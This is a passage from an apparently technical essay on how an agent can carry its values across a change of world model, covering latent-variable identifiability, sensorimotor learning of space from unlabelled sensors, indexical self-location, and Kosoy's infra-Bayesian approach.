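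In those simulations, Liu and colleagues matched each latent with a learned coordinate and averaged the rank correlations, so a perfect score was 1. With five latents, the score rose from 0.857 for five different actions to 0.959 for fifty. The score for five actions is surprisingly high, given that the theorem requires eleven. Scores fell when actions could change only the means or only the variances. Each simulated episode used a single fixed action, so the state never influenced the choice of action, as it would for an agent pursuing a goal.

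The method, A-JEPA, also separated the latents better than two earlier methods on images from four simulated control tasks. In one task, a robot arm moves a cube. A nonlinear decoder could recover 98.9% of the variance in the state from the embeddings of PLDM, an earlier method, but PLDM's matching score was only 0.485 because its embeddings mixed the latents together. A-JEPA scored 0.865 on this task in the run that the researchers used to choose the embedding size, though it did less well on the cube's height and the gripper's opening. It scored only 0.620 on a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block.

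### Interventions on latent variables

Researchers in causal representation learning study the same problem using interventions, which change how the world produces one or more latent variables. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, and a soft one changes their influence without removing it. Most results in this field assume interventions on every latent variable, one at a time.

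Even that may not separate the variables. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists several earlier results in which soft interventions recover each variable only up to a mixture with its ancestors, meaning its direct and indirect causes. Suppose cloud cover affects temperature, and temperature affects humidity. The learner can then isolate cloud cover, but its estimate of temperature may include cloud cover, and its estimate of humidity may include both temperature and cloud cover.

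Ng and colleagues narrow down which variables can stay mixed when the noise is additive and Gaussian and the environments differ in enough ways. Each variable then stays mixed only with direct causes that also directly affect everything it directly affects. In this example, cloud cover does not directly affect humidity, so the learner can recover temperature without mixing in other variables. Humidity affects nothing, so its one direct cause, temperature, automatically meets the condition and may stay mixed with it. An agent that wanted moist air might therefore end up valuing warm air as well.

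Interventions can also affect several variables at once. BISCUIT, a method that Phillip Lippe and colleagues published in 2023, assumes that at each step the agent either interacts with a variable or leaves it alone. A robot that presses a light switch, for instance, interacts with the light but not the stove. The method doesn't require information about which variables the agent is affecting, because it distinguishes the variables by their different patterns of interaction.

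Patterns of this kind can greatly reduce the number of interventions. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) point out that if each environment intervenes on only one variable, the number of environments must grow in proportion to d, the number of variables. They prove that about log d environments can be enough if each intervenes on several. For every pair of variables, some environment must intervene on the first but not the second, and another on the second but not the first. Four environments can do this for six variables if a different pair of environments intervenes on each variable. By the same kind of counting, thirteen are enough for 1,716 variables.

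However, the conditions are demanding in other ways. Observations must be linear functions of the latents, and each intervention must hold its targets at a fixed value. Lee and colleagues also need data from an environment without interventions and from two noise settings, with each variable's noise changing by a different factor between the two. If the variables don't affect one another, the two noise settings are enough to separate them without any interventions.

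The table compares the four main results. All of them also leave open which learned coordinate goes with which latent.

| Result | What the actions or interventions must do | What else remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Vary in every direction once the state is given | One rotation or reflection of all the latents |
| Liu and colleagues | Change the latents' distributions in 2d + 1 sufficiently different ways | An invertible distortion of each latent |
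| Ng and colleagues | Change the causal mechanisms in enough different ways | Mixing of each latent with some of its direct causes |
| Lee and colleagues | Hold about log d different sets of latents fixed | The scale of each latent |

All of these results take for granted that someone knows which action or environment produced which data.

### Agents that always do what they prefer

A competent agent usually takes the action it thinks best. If the state determines that action, the agent's action excitation is zero, and its data are like those from the greenhouse without noise. An agent can therefore be very good at getting what it wants and still have little evidence about what its other actions would do.

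*Dual-Frontier* (2026) includes a theorem that a world model can be exactly right about everything that happens while an agent follows its policy and still be ambiguous about actions the agent doesn't try. More episodes under the same policy would not resolve that ambiguity, no matter how many.

Robot data have the same weakness. Liu, Feng and colleagues observe in *World Action Verifier* (2026) that these data contain few poor actions, and that collecting data on varied actions is slow, expensive and sometimes unsafe. Their method imagines plausible future states, works out which action might lead to each, and tries the action for which the world model's prediction differs most from the imagined state. On nine simulated tasks, the method learned from about half as much data as existing methods.

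Small deviations may do very little harm. In the greenhouse, setting σ = 0.1 adds only 0.0025 to the variance of the next temperature. But others, such as steering slightly off a mountain road, are very dangerous, and an agent can't always know in advance which ones are safe.

A change of policy may also give an agent useful variation. Suppose the greenhouse agent follows a = −0.4z exactly for a month and then a = −0.8z exactly for a month. The first month's data give A − 0.4B = 0.7, and the second month's give A − 0.8B = 0.5. Solving the two equations gives the true values, A = 0.9 and B = 0.5. An agent that adopts a new model will often change its plans too, so its records from before and after may contain the variation it needs, provided it uses the same encoder for both sets of images.

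An agent's choice of actions may also reveal something about its goals. *CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that learn from demonstrations. When a robot stacks blocks, its actions depend on the positions of the blocks and not on the tablecloth. A model can still mix the two and fit the demonstrations perfectly, so seeing the actions is not enough to separate them. The paper proves that, under some further conditions, a learner can separate them if its actions depend on as few latent variables as the true actions do.

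An agent could treat its past behaviour as demonstrations and find which parts of its new model its earlier choices depended on. This would narrow down what it valued, but not completely, because the relevant latents could still be mixed with one another and would include obstacles the agent had avoided as well as things it wanted.

### How well real agents meet the assumptions

All these theorems assume that each observation determines the latent state. The ring of rooms violates this assumption, and so does a single picture of a swinging pendulum, which doesn't show how fast the pendulum is moving. When Liu and colleagues hid more and more of the observed coordinates in their simulations, the matching score fell from 0.958 to 0.531.

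The theorems for JEPAs also assume that the embedding has exactly as many coordinates as the world has latents, a number a real agent would not know. On the simulated control tasks, Liu and colleagues tried several embedding sizes, and in one case used ten coordinates for a two-dimensional position. They chose between sizes partly by comparing the embeddings with the true states, which an agent could not do because the true state is what it is trying to find.

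Zhang and colleagues also require linear dynamics and Gaussian states, conditions that even a pendulum doesn't meet. Liu and colleagues allow nonlinear dynamics, but their training method assumes Gaussian noise. Using noise with more extreme values instead made little difference, but uniform noise did more harm. Both theorems also assume unlimited data and perfect training.

Even when these conditions hold, the model may recover only the average result of an action. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers that average, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat in a hidden current. A model trained on what actually happened can predict where a course leads on average, but it can't by itself predict where another course would have led in the same current. The proposed correction adds the difference between the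 model's predictions for the two courses to the boat's actual position.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three current methods, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple simulated systems: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and the two-jointed arm Reacher. They call a model faithful if its embedding determines the state and if predicting the next embedding gives the same result as acting and then encoding what the agent sees. None of the methods learned a faithful model, and they had particular trouble estimating velocities from images.

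An agent's success at its task doesn't reveal such failures. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found no significant correlation between the reward it earned and how accurately it predicted 30 steps ahead. TD-MPC2 also learns separate networks that choose actions and estimate future reward, which can compensate for a poor model. When the researchers removed these networks and planned with the learned dynamics alone, performance with image input dropped sharply on the pendulum and the cart. An agent that translated its values through such a model could have a long record of success and still get the translation wrong.

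## What can an agent work out from a body whose sensors and motors come without labels?

So far the agent has known what each of its signals meant. The heater was on the same wire in the old model and the new one, and "red" meant the same door. An agent loses this knowledge if someone copies its software into a different robot or rewires the robot it has. It then receives one list of numbers and sends out another, without knowing what any of them means. It can still work out a lot, because its body limits how these numbers can vary together.

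### Changes an agent can undo

In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), the mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that people get the idea of space from their own movements. He thought sensations by themselves have no spatial character, and he doubted that a person with only one eye that could not move would ever arrange its images as we do.

Suppose a white cup slides to the left across someone's field of view. The person can get the original image back by turning left. If the cup becomes red instead, no movement will bring back the white. The first is a change of position and the second a change of state. A being that never moved couldn't tell them apart, because it couldn't undo either.

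An agent can apply this test without labels, because it only has to notice that some combination of outputs restores an earlier set of inputs. If a trolley carries the agent from one room of the ring to the next, the agent can undo the change by going back, but it can't undo a new coat of paint on the red door by moving. The test also makes the agent's idea of space depend on the world it grows up in. Poincaré argued that beings with minds and senses like ours could come to place events in four dimensions, given suitable impressions.

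### Counting the dimensions of space

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, turned this idea into an algorithm that finds how many dimensions such changes have. The Neurorobotics Project's *Documentation* for a later version of the program describes the steps:

1. Keep the motor commands fixed while the surroundings change, and set aside every input that stays the same. These inputs, such as the felt position of a joint, carry information only about the body.
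2. Keep the surroundings fixed, vary the motor commands slightly, and count the independent ways in which the remaining inputs change. Call this number p.
3. Keep the motor commands fixed, let the surroundings vary, and count again to get e.
4. Let both vary, and count again to get b.

The number of dimensions is then

d = p + e − b.

The formula works because small changes in the inputs add up like vectors. The changes that the body can cause form a space of dimension p, those that the surroundings can cause form a space of dimension e, and together they span b dimensions. The agent can undo the changes that both can cause. The sum p + e counts the dimensions of these shared changes twice, and b counts them once, so their dimension is d = p + e − b. Suppose a camera slides along a rail and watches two lamps that slide along the same line. Moving the camera changes the inputs in one way,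 and moving the lamps changes them in two independent ways. Moving all three still changes them in only two, because the inputs depend only on where the lamps are relative to the camera. So d = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, the dimension of the rail.

The Neurorobotics Project's *Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms* describes three simulated bodies. The simplest has an arm with four joints and two eyes, each with 20 light sensors, in a world with three lamps. Each eye has three coordinates of position and three of orientation, so p should be 12, and the three lamps should give e = 9. Moving the eyes and lamps together rigidly changes nothing the eyes can detect, so b should be 12 + 9 − 6 = 15. Then d = 12 + 9 − 15 = 6, for three directions of movement and three axes of rotation.

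The second body has ten joints and four eyes, whose pupils adjust automatically to keep the total light in each eye constant. Its world has five lamps of varying brightness. The third is the same except that it controls its own pupils. This should raise d to 7, because it can now compensate for a brighter lamp by narrowing its pupils. Poincaré's test therefore counts a dimension that isn't spatial. The agent could still identify that dimension by making changes in different orders. Turning and then stepping forward leads to a different place from stepping forward and then turning, but narrowing the pupils has the same effect before or after any movement.

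The counts are easy to get wrong in practice. An example in the Neurorobotics Project's code gives p = 10, e = 5 and b = 11 for the simplest body, so it finds only four dimensions. Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues say in a follow-up, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, that part of the original method needed unrealistic accuracy.

They tested a more robust version on the head of a virtual rat with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. A random matrix scrambled the 90 sensor signals into 300 inputs, and another turned 300 outputs into 16 controls for the head, eyes, pupils and eyelids. The algorithm found 14 dimensions for the body rather than 16, because closing an eyelid has the same effect on the total light as narrowing that eye's pupil. It found 27 for the surroundings, which contained nine lamps that could each move in three dimensions.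 The body and surroundings together spanned 35 dimensions, so d = 14 + 27 − 35 = 6. The algorithm also found motor commands for six independent movements that the rat could use to undo changes, and all of them moved the head rigidly. It could not yet tell which were rotations and which were shifts.

*Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018) describes a simulated agent that recovers the shape of a space as well as its dimension. The agent's arm has more joints than it needs, so many joint settings put the retina at its tip in the same position and orientation. These settings give the same image in any surroundings, so the agent can treat them as one. When its surroundings were varied enough, the agent recovered a space shaped like a plane combined with a circle, where the plane represents the retina's position and the circle its orientation.

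### What the structure of space leaves open

Suppose the rat also learned exactly how its movements combine. Each movement takes a point x to Rx + t, where R is a rotation and t is a shift. Doing (R, t) and then (R′, t′) gives the movement (R′R, R′t + t′). Now replace every R with MRM⁻¹ and every t with cMt, where M is any rotation or reflection and c is a positive number. The shift of the combined movement becomes

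(MR′M⁻¹)(cMt) + cMt′ = cM(R′t + t′),

which is just what the replacement rule gives for the original combination. The rule for combining movements is therefore the same as before. It can't tell the agent which way the axes point, how long a metre is, or whether the agent has the world the right way round or in mirror image.

Philipona and colleagues prove that what their method looks for doesn't depend on how the sensors encode information, as long as no information is lost. The method therefore works on an unknown body, but it can't tell which eye is the left one, because swapping the signals from the two eyes only changes the encoding.

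### How a robot can map its own sensors

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, gave an agent the harder task of learning enough about a simulated robot to navigate with it. The robot had a ring of 24 outward-facing distance sensors (one of them broken), a battery gauge, and a compass with four separate signals. Two motor signals drove its left and right treads, which were like a tank's. The agent knew only that it had 29 inputs and two outputs, and that nothing changed when both outputs were zero.

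The agent began by moving at random for five minutes in a six-by-four-metre room. It classed two sensors as similar if their readings were usually close and had similar distributions. Neighbouring distance sensors passed this test because they usually faced the same wall. Sensors on opposite sides of the ring might not, but the agent linked them through chains of neighbours. This grouped the 23 working distance sensors together and left the other six sensors on their own.

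To work out the layout of the group, the agent treated the average difference between two sensors' readings as the distance between them. It then looked for positions that reproduced the distances between all 253 pairs of the 23 sensors as closely as possible. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation, and the resulting layout was a ring with a gap where the broken sensor belonged. *Calibration by correlation using metric embedding from non-metric similarities* (2013) uses a similar principle to calibrate a camera by waving it around. This works because, under suitable random motion, the correlation between two pixels depends only on the angle between their directions.

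Rotating the whole layout or flipping it over doesn't change the distances. Suppose the agent moves into a second robot of the same design, whose wires arrive in an unknown order. If all 24 sensors work, there are 48 ways to match one ring to the other, 24 rotations and 24 reflections. If the same sensor is broken in both robots, it narrows the choice as the red door did, leaving only two matches, the correct one and its reflection through the gap.

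The agent then used the layout to study its motors. It tried many combinations of the two motor signals and recorded how each one, on average, shifted the pattern of readings around the ring. Principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in data, identified turning first and advancing second. For each, the agent found the motor signals that produced it and those that produced its opposite. Because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, the agent had one control for turning and one for advancing but could not tell left from right or forwards from backwards.

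Pierce and Kuipers got the same two controls from a robot with separate motors for turning and advancing. An agent that moved from one of these robots to the other could therefore translate most of what it knew about its actions, and would only have to work out the sign of each control.

The surroundings can distort what an agent learns about its body. In a room half a metre wide, opposite sensors tended to give similar readings, so the best layout had four dimensions and the agent found three basic motions instead of two. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later described the 1997 work as solving "a very restricted version" of the problem.

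### Symmetries in the signals themselves

In *The Role of Symmetry in Structural Bootstrapping*, Henderson, Peng and colleagues repeated the grouping experiment with runs of different lengths. Accuracy peaked at about five minutes but was never perfect. They also object that moving both motors randomly at once makes it hard to tell which motor affects which sensor.

Their own method looks for symmetries within each signal. A repeating signal looks the same after a shift in time, and the histogram of random noise around a fixed value looks the same when mirrored. Sensors of one type often have similar noise, so a robot can group them while standing still. In simulations, the method grouped sensors perfectly after 20 seconds. With a real camera and microphone, it separated 625 pixels from the microphone by the variance of their noise. But it can't work without noise. Pierce and Kuipers simulated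 noiseless sensors, so while their robot stood still, its working distance sensors would have looked as constant as the broken one.

The agent can then work out how its sensors are arranged by turning once on the spot. Each distance sensor gives the same series of readings as its neighbour, slightly earlier or later, with a delay proportional to the angle between them. The delays also show the order in which the sensors pass a given wall when the turning signal is positive. This order rules out reflections of the ring, as labelled moves did for the ring of rooms, but only if the agent knows that a positive signal means a left turn. Otherwise, a mirror-image ring with the motor wired backwards would give the same delays.

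### When a body is its own mirror image

A symmetric body gives an agent a left and a right only if its wires have labels. If the agent knows which wire comes from the left sensor, it can rule out a mirror image of the world, because that would exchange the left and right readings. If the wires have no labels, a mirror image of the body, its signals and its surroundings gives the agent exactly the same experience as the original.

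The robot with treads has three symmetries of this kind if all its distance sensors work. One broken sensor can remove some or all of them, depending on where it is.

| Symmetry | "Forwards" becomes | "Turn left" becomes | Broken sensor positions that leave it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right mirror | Forwards | Turn right | Straight ahead or straight behind |
| Front–back mirror | Backwards | Turn right | Directly to the left or right |
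| Half turn | Backwards | Turn left | None |

In Pierce and Kuipers' robot, the broken sensor removes all three because it points 60 degrees to the left of straight ahead. If that sensor had worked, the compass wouldn't have helped, because the compass also fits the mirror image when its unlabelled north and south signals are swapped.

An uneven body therefore helps, but only if the unevenness is large enough to measure. Suppose the left of two sensors reads 1% higher than the right on average, and each reading has a random error of 10%. The agent would need about 1,800 independent readings from each sensor for the difference to reach three standard errors.

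The unevenness also has to be the same before and after the change of body. If the old robot had a worn left tread and the new one has a worn right tread, the agent will get the best fit by mistaking left for right. The agent may do better to rely on its surroundings. If both robots explore the same irregular building, only one way of laying the new map over the old will preserve all the distances, and that alignment also shows whether the agent has to flip the new map.

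Robots that learn models of themselves may get this information from outside. In 2025, Sizhe Lester Li and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that uses video of a robot carrying out random commands to learn how each point on the robot's body responds to each motor. The method makes no assumptions about the robot's materials or motors. But its training video comes from several calibrated cameras, and the calibration fixes which side is which.

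### Goggles that reverse the world

Experiments with reversing goggles test what happens when one channel has the wrong labels and the others are still correct. In the 1890s, the psychologist George Stratton covered one eye and wore lenses over the other that turned everything upside down and swapped left and right. He wore them for three days, and later for eight, and blindfolded himself whenever he took them off. At first he reached in the wrong direction and had to think about each movement. By the end he could move about quite easily, and when he removed the lenses he made mistakes in the opposite direction for a while.

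In longer experiments in Innsbruck, Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler had people wear mirrors or prisms in everyday life. After several weeks with goggles that swapped left and right, one man rode a motorcycle through the city. In 2000, Kaoru Sekiyama and colleagues reported that people who wore such goggles for over a month developed a new mapping between sight and hand and could still use the old one.

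Researchers agree that skilled action recovers but disagree about how things look afterwards. Stratton reported moments when the scene seemed upright. One of Kohler's subjects saw cars driving on the correct side of the road with their number plates still in mirror writing. David Linden and colleagues (1999) studied four people who wore inverting goggles for six to ten days. All quickly regained their skills, but none reported that the world looked upright again, and their judgements of shape from shading still followed the inverted image. These experiments had very few participants, and much of the evidence for upright vision comes from participants' own reports.

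Another possibility, which Charles Harris defended in the 1960s, is that sight stays the same and the felt position of the arm changes to match it. Either change would make reaching accurate again, so accurate reaching doesn't show which one happened.

An agent can find and correct a reversed camera in the same way. It turns left, expects the view to sweep right, and sees it sweep left. This works only because the camera's signal conflicts with something else. Stratton's muscles and sense of touch still had their old connections, so he could miss a cup and feel that he had missed it. He would never have missed if every channel had been reversed together, along with the world.

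### Knowing the space without knowing the goal

The goggles changed where the cup seemed to be, but the people wearing them still wanted it. They could recognise it by its shape and use, and only had to relearn how to reach it. An agent in an unlabelled body may have no such cues for recognising what it wants, and what it needs to find out depends on the goal.

| What the agent values | What it needs besides the structure of space |
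|---|---|
| Being equally far from two walls | Which readings come from those walls |
| Being one metre from a wall | How long a metre is in the new model |
| Having a wall on its left | Which side is left |
| Being in room 0 | A landmark, or a route from one |
| Having a full battery | Which signal is the battery gauge |

Poincaré's test can even pick out changes that are irrelevant to an agent's values. The lamps around the virtual rat could move in 27 independent ways, and the rat could undo only six of them by moving its head. The other 21 change how the lamps are arranged relative to one another. If an agent cared about the arrangement, everything it valued would lie in those 21 dimensions, which the algorithm uses only to isolate the other six.

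Pierce and Kuipers deliberately excluded goals such as survival and avoiding pain. Their agent looked for features it could reliably control, and it classed the battery voltage as constant because it fell so slowly, which ruled it out as something to control. An agent that wanted a full battery would have to remember how its old voltage sensor behaved in order to find the sensor again. It might remember, for example, that the reading fell slowly everywhere and rose only at the charging station.

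## What does it add to know which state is here and now?

An agent stays in the same place when it changes its model of the world. If it was in room 5 of the ring just before the change, it is in room 5 just after, whatever the new model calls that room. The agent's current location is indexical information, meaning information about which state, place or individual is "here", "now" or "me". Philosophers have argued that no amount of other information can replace it.

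Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would not explain why he stopped unless he also believed "I am John Perry".

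Another of Perry's examples is closer to the ring. The author of a hiking guide knows which trail leads out of the wilderness from Gilmore Lake, but he doesn't know whether he is standing beside Gilmore Lake or one of two others. He starts walking once he believes "that is Gilmore Lake". Two lost campers could agree with every sentence in the guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis treats believing something as ascribing a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does, and everyone in that world shares this property. Only one god has the property of living on the tallest mountain,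 so neither god can work out from a complete description of the world whether he has it.

People are usually better off than the gods because they can compare what they know with what they see. Lewis borrows Perry's case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building. He can't work out who or where he is from these alone. But if he learns that exactly one person is seeing what he now sees, and that this person is Lingens on the sixth floor, he can conclude that he is Lingens and that he is on the sixth floor. The agent in the ring can locate itself in the same way when it sees the red door.

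Some philosophers think these puzzles are only examples of Frege's puzzle, in which someone believes that the morning star is bright but not that the evening star is, because they don't know that both are Venus. Torre and Weber reply in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that objective information can resolve Frege's cases but can't by itself resolve puzzles about oneself. The person in Frege's puzzle can learn from astronomy that both stars are Venus, but the gods already know all the objective facts.

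The gods, though, have trouble acting on their values, not translating them. If a god valued being on the tallest mountain, he could find that mountain in a new model from its description, but he wouldn't know whether he was already there. The agent in the plain ring can't even describe the room it values, because any description of that room fits the other eleven equally well.

### Pointing at one of two identical spheres

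Black (1952), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, examines the principle that no two things share all their properties. One speaker in his dialogue describes a universe that contains only two iron spheres, each a mile across and exactly alike. The spheres share every property, including their distance from each other. When the second speaker asks him to consider one of the spheres, he answers that he can't, because nothing distinguishes it. He admits that a visitor could enter, see one sphere on the left and call it "a", or paint a red mark on it, but says this would be a different universe because it would contain the visitor.

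An agent in the ring is already such a visitor. It can point to the room it is in whichever model it uses, even though it can't describe that room.

An agent that can point to the room it is in may not be able to recognize that room later. In the earlier example, the action "enter" leads at random from a hall to one of two identical rooms, A and B. While the agent is in A, it can match "this room" in its new model with A in its old one, and so tell which room it values. But if it goes back to the hall and enters again, it can't tell whether it is in the same room as before, unless it had painted a red mark on the wall.

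### Marking the current room

Suppose the agent is in room 5 of the plain ring when it changes models, and that it can find its position in both. A translation must then send the new model's "here" to room 5. Like the red door, this leaves 2 of the 24 symmetries, the identity and the reflection that swaps room i with room 10 − i. The valued room, room 0, is five doorways away, but the agent doesn't know in which direction. The labelled moves rule out the reflection, which leaves only the identity and tells the agent to go anticlockwise. (If the agent had been in room 0 or room 6, its position would have been enough, because the reflection through those rooms leaves room 0 in place.)

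The same is true of any deterministic system in which the agent can reach every state from its current state, c. If a symmetry respects the actions, where it sends c determines where it sends every other state, as with the bound for labelled actions. The identity leaves c in place, so no other such symmetry does.

An agent that knows its position also doesn't have to try every old state as the match for one new state. With 1,000 states and four actions, it needs 4,000 checks instead of up to four million.

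The agent can mark a past state instead of its current one. Suppose it has fallen through a trapdoor into a cell it can't leave. If it remembers which room it fell from and can find that room in both models, it can mark that room, and the proof then covers everything it could have reached from there. An agent that can't retrace its steps should therefore mark the earliest state it can identify in both models.

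### Telling a stranger which side is left

Left and right are a familiar case in which description fails. Scientific American's *A Galactic Challenge* imagines aliens who send us a spaceship blueprint as a list of x, y and z coordinates. The ship must travel with a right-handed twist, but we don't know how the aliens arrange their axes, so we might build its mirror image. They have words for left and right, but we don't know which word means which. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, Martin Gardner first described this puzzle, the Ozma problem, in his 1964 book *The Ambidextrous Universe*.

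One solution is to refer to objects that we and the aliens can both observe. Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge Part III* suggests naming the Milky Way and three other galaxies that don't all lie in one plane. If the aliens know only the distances between the named galaxies, one galaxy leaves every rotation and reflection about it possible, two leave those that keep the line between them in place, and three leave a single reflection, which the fourth rules out. Labelled pushes reduced the symmetries of a three-dimensional space in the same steps, from O(3) to the identity.

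The aliens could also use the radio signal itself. They can transmit a wave whose electric field turns like a corkscrew as it travels, and tell us that this is what they mean by right-handed. Our receiver can detect which way the field turns.

The other solution relies on an asymmetry in the laws of physics. Until 1957, all the known laws held equally well for mirror images of physical processes. Then Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues lined up radioactive cobalt-60 nuclei in a magnetic field and found that they emitted more electrons in one direction along the field than in the other. As the US standards agency NIST explains, a mirror image would reverse the nuclei's spin but not the direction in which most of the electrons leave, so it would show something that doesn't happen.

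Feynman (1957) turned the result into instructions for a distant being who wants to put the heart on the correct side of a model human. The being places the model so that the cobalt emits electrons from foot to head, then sends a current of electrons through a wire from the face to the back of the head. The magnetic field pushes the wire to the left, where the heart goes.

Feynman added that a being made of antimatter would put the heart on the wrong side, and that nobody could tell it which kind of matter it was made of. Physicists have since found processes that distinguish matter from antimatter. MinutePhysics' *How to Tell Matter From Antimatter* gives the example of the decay of neutral kaons, which are short-lived particles.

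If the laws are asymmetric, the mirror image is not a true symmetry of the world. A shared object doesn't change the symmetry of the laws, but it gives both sides one particular thing that a reflection would change. An agent translating its own values usually has a shared object, because both of its models describe its current location. A programmer who sends written goals to an agent in an unfamiliar building is more like the aliens. If the entrance opens into a ring, "Go to the room five doorways from the entrance" is ambiguous unless the programmer and the agent agree on what "clockwise" means.

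### Hypotheses with their own translations

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has outlined a model of learning agents that combines fixed actions, fixed observations and a marked state. The agent permanently keeps one ontological model, which has an initial state and rewards attached to its states. For each state and action, the ontological model gives a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation, so it can leave some probabilities unspecified.

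Every hypothesis the agent considers has its own states, initial state and transition rule. It also has an interpretation map, ι, which sends each of its states to a state of the ontological model. The map has to respect all three anchors:

1. It sends the hypothesis's initial state to the initial state of the ontological model.
2. If the agent translates the predicted results of an action with ι, leaving the names of the action and the observations unchanged, the ontological model must allow those results.

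The reward for a state s is r(ι(s)), where r is the reward function of the ontological model. This is de Blanc's composition with ι in place of φ. But de Blanc's agent adopts a new model and then searches for a translation, while Kosoy's agent considers only hypotheses that already have one.

A loose ontological model can accommodate many discoveries. Suppose an agent starts at the left end of de Blanc's corridor, and its ontological model has only three states: left end, middle and right end. Moving right from the middle may leave the agent there or take it to the right end, with unspecified probabilities, and moving left works similarly. Corridors of four, five or fifty locations all fit this model if ι sends every inner location to "middle". The agent can therefore learn that the corridor is longer than it thought and still want to stand at the right end.

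However, the current-state proof no longer applies, because an action can lead to more than one state. Suppose the sensor gives the same reading at the right end as in the middle. In the five-location corridor, ι can map location 5 to "right end", as intended, or to "middle", because the ontological model allows an agent to stay in the middle while it keeps moving right. Under the second interpretation, the agent would see no way to reach what it values. Both interpretations predict the same readings, so no experience would favour either. Kosoy leaves open what an agent can be sure of learning when it can't distinguish some hypotheses by observation.

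### Using the agent's own program as the anchor

Marking the current state is easy when the states are rooms, but harder when they are arrangements of fields and particles. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, point out that the laws of physics give no observer a special place. An agent that learns about the world in terms of its own actions and observations must add bridge rules to those laws, specifying where it is and how the fields there produce its camera's readings. These rules can be very complicated.

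Describing the world in terms of an agent's own readings can also make strange hypotheses look reasonable. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy gave the example of someone throwing a towel over an agent's camera. The agent might take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black, because "all pixels black" is a very simple condition in terms of its readings and adds little complexity to its model. In terms of particles, the same condition would be an absurdly contrived exception.

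Kosoy and Appel argue that a map from physical states to the states an agent values is a kind of bridge rule and has the same problem. For instance, a hypothesis could add, with little extra complexity, that the laws change when all the paperclips are red. Kosoy's interpretation maps also seem open to this objection.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis instead describes the universe from no particular viewpoint, together with the outputs that programs might have. ("Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent uses sets of probability distributions and plans by assuming the worst one in the set.) The agent knows its own source code and looks for where in that universe the code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. If the code isn't running anywhere, the agent can more or less ignore the hypothesis.

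This requires a definition of what it means for a universe to run a program, which Kosoy and Appel give using a mathematical operation called the bridge transform. Roughly, a universe runs a program if its physical state carries information about the program's output. Suppose a program will output 0 or 1, and the agent doesn't know which. A lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.2 if it is 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.3 in total, so the chance that the universe is not running the program is at most 0.3. The theory never rules out that a program is running, because the universe might contain small details that depend on the program's output but are missing from the hypothesis.

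An agent of this kind values computations instead of physical states. If it cares only about its own experiences, the relevant computation is its own program, including its inputs. If it wants diamonds, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that defines "diamond". The physical states can then differ between hypotheses without changing what the agent values. In Soares's example, the nuclear model would still contain diamond if nuclei and electrons carried out the calculation that the old atomic physics described. But someone has to specify that calculation, much as with Kosoy's ontological model.

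The program also has to stay the same across the ontology shift. It can still adopt a new model without changing its code, because it takes the agent's whole history as input. An agent that rewrote its code would first have to decide which later programs counted as itself.

### When the agent could be in either of two places

An agent may not be sure where it is in its new model. Suppose it is in room 5 of its old model, and its new model is a floor plan that labels the twelve rooms a to l in clockwise order. Based on a weak radio signal, the agent is in room c with probability 0.7 and in room g with probability 0.3. The agent knows what its moves do, so each of these possible positions gives exactly one translation.

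| | If the agent is in room c | If the agent is in room g |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Where the valued room is on the plan | j | b |
| Where five anticlockwise moves lead | j | b |
| Where three clockwise moves lead | f | j |

The agent doesn't know which room on the plan it values, but if it moves anticlockwise five times, it is certain to get there. Its uncertainty matters only if it has to name the room on the plan, for example to send another robot there. It should then name room j, which is right 70% of the time.

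To use the table correctly, the agent must keep each position together with its translation. If it instead averages the translations, which gives room j a utility of 0.7 and room b a utility of 0.3, and then treats these utilities as fixed, learning where it is can make it worse off. For example, if it learns that it is in room g, it will make three clockwise moves to room j, although the room it valued was b.

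The agent's uncertainty about its position in the old model is more serious. If a trolley has left the agent in either room 5 or room 11, room 0 is either five doorways anticlockwise or one doorway clockwise, and the agent has to choose a direction. But the agent already had this problem before the ontology shift, so the translation adds no new error.

Copying can create the same uncertainty. Suppose someone copies the agent's program and memory into an identical robot in room 11. Both robots remember being in room 5, but only the original is right. Like Lewis's gods, each could know everything about the building, including where both robots are, and still not know which one it is. Since they run the same program on the same inputs, they will make the same moves. Five anticlockwise moves will take the original to room 0 and the copy to room 6. If the goal is for some robot to be in room 0,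 this plan will certainly succeed. If each robot wants to be there itself and thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the copy, it will give the plan an even chance of success.

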